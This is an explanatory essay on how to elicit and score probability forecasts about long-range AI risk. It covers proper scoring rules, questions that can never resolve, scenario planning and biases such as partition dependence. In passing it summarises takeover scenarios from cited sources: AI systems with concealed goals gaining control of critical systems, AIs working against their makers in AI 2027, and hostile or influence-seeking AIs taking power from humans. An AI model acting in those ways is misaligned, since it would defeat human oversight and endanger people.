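# Eliciting and scoring probabilities for AI futures that may never resolve

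## Why some AI forecasts can never be scored

A probability forecast expresses how likely someone thinks an event is, from 0 to 100%. Weather services and bookmakers issue these forecasts daily, and anyone can soon compare them with what happened. Researchers now collect forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) too, including the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of the practice, observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who work on AI safety rely heavily on these forecasts when they advise governments.

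Three kinds of methods are relevant to AI futures that may never resolve. In scenario planning, a group describes several possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for each, often without assigning probabilities. In structured expert elicitation, an organiser follows a fixed procedure to elicit specialists' probabilities and combine them. In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions, and the organiser ranks or pays them by score. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), this reveals which people "generate more accurate probability estimates on which topics".

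Much of the argument about AI is between two groups of forecasters, superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Domain experts are consulted for their knowledge of AI or its risks, not for a forecasting record. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022 with 169 participants.

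### Resolution

Resolving a forecasting question means deciding its outcome under rules written beforehand. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, likens those rules to a legal contract that sets what people are predicting and how they agree to be judged on accuracy. If two careful readers understand the rules differently, one of them will probably score poorly through no fault of their own.

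Administrators at Metaculus can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They use Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case. This happens occasionally with questions about elections and oil prices, but it is usual with the largest questions about AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the result as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve soon have a debatable bearing on the long-run danger, while those that plainly matter may take decades to resolve.

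### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

After resolution, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. A badly chosen rule gives people a reason to misreport. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and suppose the penalty is simply the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

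p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

If a forecaster believes the risk p is 3%, the term in q is positive, so the penalty falls as q falls. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting zero.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, squares the distance. The expected penalty becomes

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the single best one, and any other costs the square of its distance from the belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version of the Brier score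 with every value doubled, so that it runs from 0 to 2. The ranking of forecasters is the same.)

The logarithmic score, which dates back to at least 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln q if the event occurred and ln(1 − q) if it did not. The best possible score is zero. The expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest only at q = p, so this rule is also strictly proper.

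The Brier and logarithmic rules treat small probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster says 3%, another says 0.38%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.94 and 0.99, but their logarithmic scores are −3.5 and −5.6. Good forecasts on other questions could make up for the Brier score of 1 that a forecast of zero would get, but not for its logarithmic score of minus infinity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic rules for existential risk for this reason. The choice of rule can also change which forecaster looks better. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* compares many strictly proper rules on forecasts of world events and reports that conclusions varied greatly from rule to rule.

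Some scholars would penalize underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates are so much worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that policymakers should account for this asymmetry by weighing an unbiased forecast against the stakes, and that building it into the score would damage forecasters' credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think the logarithmic score already pushes forecasts upwards, because a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will report its higher end to avoid the enormous penalty for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. They are partly right, but the higher forecast need not be a distortion. Under any strictly proper rule, someone who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. That figure is near the top of the range in orders of magnitude, but it is the average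 of the two and therefore the person's actual probability.

### Four reasons a question may go unscored

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome. A question may never have one, or may have one too late, for four reasons, and several of these apply at once to the hardest questions about AI.

One is that the date is too far off. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, which nobody now forecasting will see answered. A more extreme case comes from FRI's own work on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked participants for the probability that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, and defined the term as either of two events:

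- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an unrecoverable collapse, meaning that annual world output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

The million-year window gives "unrecoverable" a definite meaning, but it also means that a collapse beginning in 2099 could not qualify until about the year 1,002,099. A fifty-year window would let the question resolve sooner but would also count disasters from which people later recovered.

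In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They consider this consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less at risk of embarrassment. The pattern would also appear if those participants expected the danger to arrive late, and only resolved questions could distinguish the two explanations.

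Waiting longer does not solve the problem of scoring extinction forecasts, because extinction would remove the people who would do the scoring or collect the reward. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment after the quarter ends. If only a surviving firm can pay, the employee should answer zero. FRI's definition has a similar asymmetry. If no collapse is under way when 2100 arrives, someone can resolve the question as No. If the answer is Yes, either nobody will be left to record it or someone will have to wait a million years to do so.

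Other questions lack an agreed measure. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked by what year, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as the "primary force" shaping the future. For the statement to be true, AI would have to be at least as powerful relative to humans as humans were relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the group concerned about AI and 2450 in the sceptical group. No statistical office measures relative power between species, and two people could look at the same world in 2045 and disagree about whether the statement was true, so part of the 405-year gap may come from different interpretations of the statement. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking instead for the country's 2050 score in a named report on political freedom. That question can be resolved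 clearly, but it is narrower, and the answer may be of little use to someone worried about collapse.

The word "cause" is also ambiguous, though less obviously. If a state used an AI system to help design a pathogen that killed most of humanity, survivors could count the dead and still dispute whether AI had caused the deaths. Question writers can set rules in advance only for the cases they think of.

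The last reason is that some forecasts are conditional, meaning they give a probability on the assumption that some other event occurs. Metaculus asks for these in pairs, one assuming that a first question resolves Yes and the other assuming that it resolves No. When the first question resolves, the platform annuls the forecast that assumed the opposite. At least one forecast in every pair therefore goes unscored, and on policy questions it is often the one that mattered. For example, if people forecast the chance of an AI disaster assuming that governments halt the training of large models, and governments never do, nobody will find out how good those forecasts were.

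Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest when a forecast is scored only if its condition comes true. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule stays proper when the organiser multiplies it by a constant, and a fixed chance of being scored is such a constant. If the condition has a 10% chance of coming true, every report carries a tenth of the expected penalty, and the honest report still has the lowest. This incentive can fail if the stakes become too small to motivate careful thought, or if the chance of scoring depends on the outcome being forecast, as it does with extinction. There is no incentive at all when everyone knows the condition is false, as with a policy that takes effect immediately when no government is about to adopt it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasts of this sort because they separate a policy's effects from the circumstances in which politicians would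 pass it, and they accept that no one can ever resolve such forecasts objectively.

### How little resolution would settle

Even without these four obstacles, resolved questions would be slow to distinguish between the main positions on AI extinction, because the probabilities in dispute are small. In the XPT, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose two forecasters answer a long series of independent questions, each about an event whose true probability is 3%. One says 3% every time and the other says 0.38%.

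When an event happens, it favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9. When it does not, it favours the rival by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Taking natural logarithms lets one add the evidence up across questions, in units called nats. An event is worth 2.07 nats to the first forecaster and a non-event costs 0.027. The average per question is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036 nats.

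This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average gap between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster requires a total gap of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which takes about 83 questions at 0.036 nats per question. If the truth were 0.38% and the rival said 3%, the average gap would be 0.019 nats and it would take about 160 questions.

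Even 83 may not be enough, because the evidence reaches 20 to 1 at that point only on average. Almost all of the evidence comes from the few events that happen, and their number varies by chance.

| Events among the 83 questions | Chance, if the truth is 3% | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 9 to 1 for the wrong forecaster |
| 1 | 20% | roughly even |
| 2 | 26% | 7 to 1 for the right forecaster |
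| 3 or more | 46% | 58 to 1 or better for the right forecaster |

After 83 resolved questions, the right forecaster has slightly less than a 50% chance of being ahead by 20 to 1. With 200 questions, the chance rises to about 85%.

Track records on ordinary questions are a poor substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two people forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each person would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the first outscores the second. The totals are this large partly because luck in which questions each person gets can outweigh the difference in skill.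 If both answer the same questions, as rivals in a tournament do, the number drops to roughly 100,000 under either rule, on the same assumptions. That is still far more than anyone has answered, and only about 1,000 of those questions would concern events below 1%, where the two forecasters differ.

Small differences in forecasting skill take many predictions to detect, even on everyday questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, calculates how many predictions are needed to distinguish such a system from the market consensus. For the small edges in its simulations, an 80% chance of detection required between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

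Seismology has a similar problem with rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends working out, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Its simulations use events with a probability of one in a thousand and between 2,000 and 20,000 places where one might occur. A forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 concerns a single event in a single world. The only outcome anyone could record is that humanity survived, which would raise the odds favouring a 0.38% forecast over a 3% forecast by less than 3%.

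## Writing scenarios and deciding whether to give them probabilities

People have to describe an AI future before they can estimate how likely it is. They can assign probabilities to the scenarios that planners write, but a scenario that is useful for planning may be a poor category for a probability estimate. Planners have also argued for decades about whether scenarios should have probabilities at all.

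### How scenario planning works

Herman Kahn, who analysed nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, made scenarios a tool of strategy. Nobody had fought a war with hydrogen bombs, so Kahn had no record to study and wrote out step by step how one might start. He meant the stories to show officials what could cause such a war and where someone could still prevent it, and he did not offer them as predictions.

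The usual method starts from a decision, because a company planning a refinery and a ministry drafting a law on AI need different stories. Planners list the driving forces that could change how the decision turns out, and pick the few that matter most and are hardest to predict. They combine different outcomes of those few into a handful of futures and write a story explaining how the world reaches each one. Last, they choose what to watch for as early signs that one of the futures is approaching.

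The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) clearly describes the middle steps of writing scenarios. For the first edition, begun in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 (2⁵) combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, the displacement of workers, and scores each one from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations, and the report presents five of them to officials. Being among the five is not evidence that a scenario is likely, because the experts were choosing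 for variety.

Pierre Wack, who directed this work at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981, thought that combining uncertainties was only a beginning. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes an early trial at Shell's French company, where the planners knew Kahn's approach. They combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. These led to obvious and conflicting strategies. A more elaborate set for Shell's top management covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but it also failed because the executives could not act on it.

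Wack's remedy was to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can know that a flood will reach them within days. Shell's planners found something similar in Iran, where oil reserves would soon shrink quickly relative to production under every scenario. They concluded that Iran would stop trying to pump more oil and try to raise the price. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell's management was ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

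The conclusion about Iran was a confident prediction, although Harvard Business Review (2013), in a history of the practice, says Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". That is true of the set of stories as a whole. But Wack's method depends on judging which things are nearly certain, and the dispute is about whether planners should also assign probabilities to the rest.

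### The dispute over probabilities

In 2001, climate scientists argued publicly over whether to give scenarios probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published a large set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, and its writers declined to call any of them the most likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature*. According to the summary of his article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), people must assess how likely warming is in order to combat it.

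Schneider also warned that if the experts gave no probabilities, other people would supply their own. Modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming soon did so by giving 35 of the scenarios equal weight. The resulting probabilities depend on how many scenarios of each kind the writers happened to produce, even though equal weights look neutral. If 7 of 35 scenarios have very high emissions, that outcome gets 20%. If the writers add seven more variations on it, the figure rises to 33% without any new evidence about future emissions.

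Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on population, technology and political choices that people have yet to make. They feared that readers would mistake experts' probabilities for knowledge and overlook the uncertainty.

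Planners also object on practical grounds that managers who see 60% beside one scenario may prepare for it and forget the others. They would then be relying on a single forecast, which scenarios were supposed to replace. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are right often enough that people come to rely on them, but fail when the world changes and accuracy matters most. The Government Office for Science adds that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and calculating probabilities cannot fix that. Officials can sometimes do without probabilities by finding a policy that works tolerably well in every scenario.

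Often there is no such policy. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion, would prevent a £20 billion loss in one of five scenarios and is useless in the other four. On expected cost, it is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5% chance. An official deciding whether to buy it is in effect judging whether the chance is above 5%, and must do so without the experts' help if they don't give probabilities.

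The objection about human choice is a good reason for wide ranges, but it does not rule out probabilities. Forecasters regularly estimate the chances of wars and election results, which also depend on human choices, and some do it well. The official can still learn something from an estimate of "between 2% and 10%", even though it reflects a great deal of ignorance. Grübler and Nakicenovic have a stronger case about the century-long emissions paths they were defending, because nobody has a record of accuracy over such a period and a single exact path has practically no chance of coming true. Anyone who wants probabilities has to assign them to ranges of outcomes.

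### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

Suppose a story about AI takes ten steps to reach its ending, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. At 90% a step it is 35%, and each step needs about 93% for the whole story to reach 50%. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because the story with the detail can only happen if the story without it also happens.

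People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and published a set of experiments on it in 1983. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

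Critics have replied that some students probably took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That explanation does not work for another of the experiments, which is closer to scenario writing, because no participant saw both versions of the question. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 professional analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The analysts found the suspension easier to believe when the invasion supplied a reason for it.

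Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this research to the IPCC's scenarios in 2008. They argued that detailed storylines make a few paths vivid and the alternatives hard to think of, which makes both writers and readers overconfident. They would rather analysts start from an outcome that matters to the decision and search for the many different ways it could come about.

Their advice also guards against mistaking the chance of one path for the chance of its ending, which sceptics can do with the same arithmetic. The 10.7% is the chance of one path, and other paths may lead to the same ending. If a disaster had five possible routes that didn't overlap, each with a 5% chance, it would have a 25% chance even though each story about it was improbable.

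Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting story is too calm. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, the forecaster Eli Lifland imagines that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%.

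### How three AI exercises treat likelihood

Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of AI far more capable than people, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Two official exercises from 2026, one by the UK government and one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cover similar topics in a very different way.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities, on the grounds that the future of AI is too uncertain, and they do not claim that the four scenarios cover every possibility. But they report that the experts they consulted expected performance to match the two middle scenarios and found a wide range of other levels plausible. This information about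 likelihood is too vague to use, because a reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means 3% or 30% for the accelerating scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030.

The Government Office for Science does not assess the likelihood of its five AI scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each one. This design suits that purpose but would make a poor basis for probabilities. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another, so percentages for the five would not need to add up to 100.

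*AI 2027* has much more detail. In early 2027, AI systems learn to do nearly all the coding at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China steals the company's latest model, and by the end of the year AI is better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The systems show signs of working against their makers, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its systems under control. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote the second ending partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were.

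Lifland says the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the largest matters, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, they had to specify the AI systems' goals, and Lifland recalls giving the version in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Even the year in the title was only near the most likely one. It was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, but his median had moved somewhat later by publication.

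Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their own work because they had published numerical forecasts with the AI 2027 story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated here once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

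The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given that a 50% chance before 2029.

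The update relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Still, it shows how probabilities can help forecasters find their mistakes. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, the logarithmic score for that forecast is below −3.2. The authors are now looking for the fault in the model. The OECD's stalling scenario has also fared badly this year. It has AI staying at roughly its late-2025 level until 2030, but models have already improved greatly. Because Hobbs and colleagues never said how likely stalling was, nobody can tell how good their judgement was or how much they should now change it.

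### Joining stories to estimates

Two proposals from December 2025 would keep the scenarios and add numbers to them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows its approach from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It defines risk modelling as connecting scenario building, which traces each causal step from a source of danger to the harm, with risk estimation, which gives the steps a likelihood and a severity.

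Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios and estimates each fail without the other. A scenario with no estimate cannot help anyone weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. Without a scenario, people tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, which in AI is usually a model's capabilities. But a high score on a test of biological knowledge is not enough to estimate how many people might die, because that also depends on who wants to cause harm, what else they need and which defences work. They therefore say that capability scores should be used as inputs to a risk model, not in place of its result.

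An event tree is an established tool that combines writing scenarios with assigning probabilities. The analyst starts with an event, such as a criminal group gaining access to a powerful model, and draws a branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each branch gets a probability that takes the earlier branches as given. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in harm. This guards against overrating a detailed scenario, since each added step can only lower a path's probability, and against overlooking the other ways harm could occur.

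Estimating how the steps depend on each other is the hard part. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If the second fails in half the cases where the first has failed, perhaps because the same trick defeats both, they fail together 5% of the time. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. They suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance. They also want firm guarantees against the most severe outcomes, but nobody can yet give such guarantees for current AI systems.

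An event tree contains only the dangers that its makers thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses gives every new kind of catastrophe a probability of zero. The paper proposes that permanent teams write detailed scenarios to identify catastrophes nobody has yet imagined, that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that decision-makers combine the results. The teams and underwriters would then repeat the process.

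The simplest version of their mathematics is a standard insurance model. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the cost of one. If the number and the costs are independent, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average cost. An event that underwriters expect once in 200 years, at a cost of £40 billion, adds £200 million a year.

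Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent, and the Istanbul experiment suggests why. Underwriters need a detailed story to estimate damage, but the people who made the story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Separate underwriters could also restrain pessimism by giving low probabilities to elaborate stories about implausible events.

Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for using scenarios without probabilities. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, and insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They did not have to say how likely the attack was. Insurers know which buildings they cover, so they can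 estimate the damage from an imaginary bomb fairly well. The probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is much harder for them to estimate, because they have no claims records to learn from.

Adding up the underwriters' figures also requires that no two stories describe the same catastrophe. If one team writes about an AI-enabled cyberattack and another about the collapse of a power grid, the attack may cause the collapse, and the total would then include the same catastrophe twice.

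## Dividing the future into categories that do not overlap

For probabilities to add up to 100%, the categories must form a partition, which means they are exclusive (no two can come true together) and exhaustive (at least one must come true).

If categories overlap, a forecaster's honest probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI puts many people out of work, a 60% chance that it greatly speeds up economic growth, and a 20% chance that it does neither. These probabilities are consistent, because they imply a 40% chance that both happen, but they add up to 140%. Suppose also that the organiser requires a total of 100% and awards a logarithmic score for every category that comes true. If p is the forecaster's actual probability for a category and q is the reported one, the expected score is the sum of p ln q over the categories, which is highest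 when each q equals its p divided by the total of the p's. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 43%, 43% and 14% instead of the probabilities they believe.

A gap in the list has a similar effect. Suppose the categories are slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and a forecaster thinks their probabilities are 20%, 30% and 10%, with a 40% chance of no progress at all. If the organiser annuls the question when none of the three happens, the best report is 33%, 50% and 17%. If the organiser counts no progress as slow progress, the best report for "slow" becomes 60%, and people who read only that category's description will think the forecaster expects slow progress.

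### Adding up events that overlap

Sometimes the events that matter do overlap, and all anyone has is a separate probability for each. Those probabilities still limit the chance that at least one of the events occurs:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The chance that at least one of several events happens is lowest when the less likely events happen only alongside the most likely one, and highest when no two happen together. If the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic is 5%, of an AI-enabled war 4% and of an AI system escaping control 3%, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 12%. It would be 11.5% if the three were independent, but they probably aren't, because fast progress and weak safeguards would make all of them more likely.

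Asking about the overlaps narrows the range considerably. Suppose each pair of these events has a 1% chance of happening together. Subtracting the three overlaps from 12% gives 9%, and we then add back the chance that all three happen, which is at most 1%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore between 9% and 10%. Without information about overlaps, large probabilities give a wide range. If the events have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

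### How the division changes the answer

Even a flawless partition influences the probabilities people give. The economist Bryan Caplan describes an example on Econlib (2006) from *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on how well political experts forecast. Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up, and did the same for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

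The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent. Specialists in the topic whom Tetlock classed as "foxes" were affected most. Foxes are open-minded people who usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who are committed to one theory. Tetlock later said in a talk at Edge that a total above one is "a warning sign that you're incoherent".

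*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers the explanation that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts ("unpacking" it) usually increases its support. For example, "death due to an accident" seems less likely than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident".

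Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one of four outcomes. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living one to ten years and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes could happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. Medical students in Toronto read the same case, but half judged the chance of dying in hospital and half the chance of surviving the stay. Their averages were 21% and 78%, which add up to 99%. The theory predicts both results, because both groups of students compare the same two descriptions, while each physician compares one definite outcome with a vague "anything else".

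The probability people give a category can depend on how many of its possibilities are named, even when their answers must total 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain and told them that the patient had only one condition. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named three diagnoses that the short list had left in "none of the above". "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the same possibilities got a total of 69% on the long one. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. A survey that names two AI dangers and leaves the rest to "other" will probably get too low a figure for "other".

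Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a bias that does not depend on reminding people of anything. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they propose that people first divide the probability evenly among whatever categories they see, and then adjust too little for what they know. They call this partition dependence. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, report the median answers when an event was one category and when it was several:

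| Event | As one category | As several categories |
|---|---|---|
| The Decision Analysis Society will have more than 1,000 members in five years | 12% (one of five) | 27% (four of five) |
| The Nasdaq share index will end the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 50% (three of four) |
| The Jakarta share index will end the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 75% (three of four) |

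The society's members, who study or practise decision analysis, answered the membership question. Business students answered the other two, and typically rated their knowledge at 7 out of 10 for the Nasdaq and 0 for the Jakarta index.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a weighted mixture of a person's evidence and an even split. If an event covers k of n categories and w is the weight on the even split, then

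report = w × k/n + (1 − w) × belief.

The two answers in each row determine w. For the society, it is (27 − 12)/(80 − 20), or one quarter. For the Nasdaq it is one half, and for Jakarta it is one, which means the typical student split the probability evenly. These are rough figures from medians, but they suggest that knowledge reduces the bias and that expertise in probability does not remove it.

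Fox and Clemen also checked whether reminding people of other possibilities could explain the effect. They asked for the chance that a business school other than Wharton would top a ranking. Naming four famous rivals in the description did not raise the answer, but giving each rival its own category did. Wording alone can also suggest a division. University of Chicago students gave a median of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and 15% when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of this research, reproduced most of the results but found weaker effects.

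### AI categories that overlap or leave gaps

Few lists of AI dangers are partitions, probably because people usually write them to guide research or safety work. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many of these lists and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. One list consists of malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. These categories overlap, since a race between companies could lead one of them to build a rogue AI.

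Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer to a partition in a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that they published in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios, with an "other" category for the rest:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs that have learned to seek influence take it from humans.
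- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- A war made worse by AI causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Their misuse category excludes misuse in any war that would not have happened without AI, which prevents an obvious double count. The categories still overlap elsewhere, because AIs pursuing easily measured goals could help start such a war. The categories also leave gaps. The first scenario combines a single AI with a fast takeover, so a single AI that gained power slowly would have to go under "other".

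*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sorts futures using yes-or-no questions. If AI progress soon stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, and civilisation continues in a recognisable form, the result is "Futurama" if things go well and "AI-Dystopia" if they go badly. If civilisation becomes unrecognisable, the result is "Singularia" if things go well and "Paperclipalypse" if AI destroys humanity.

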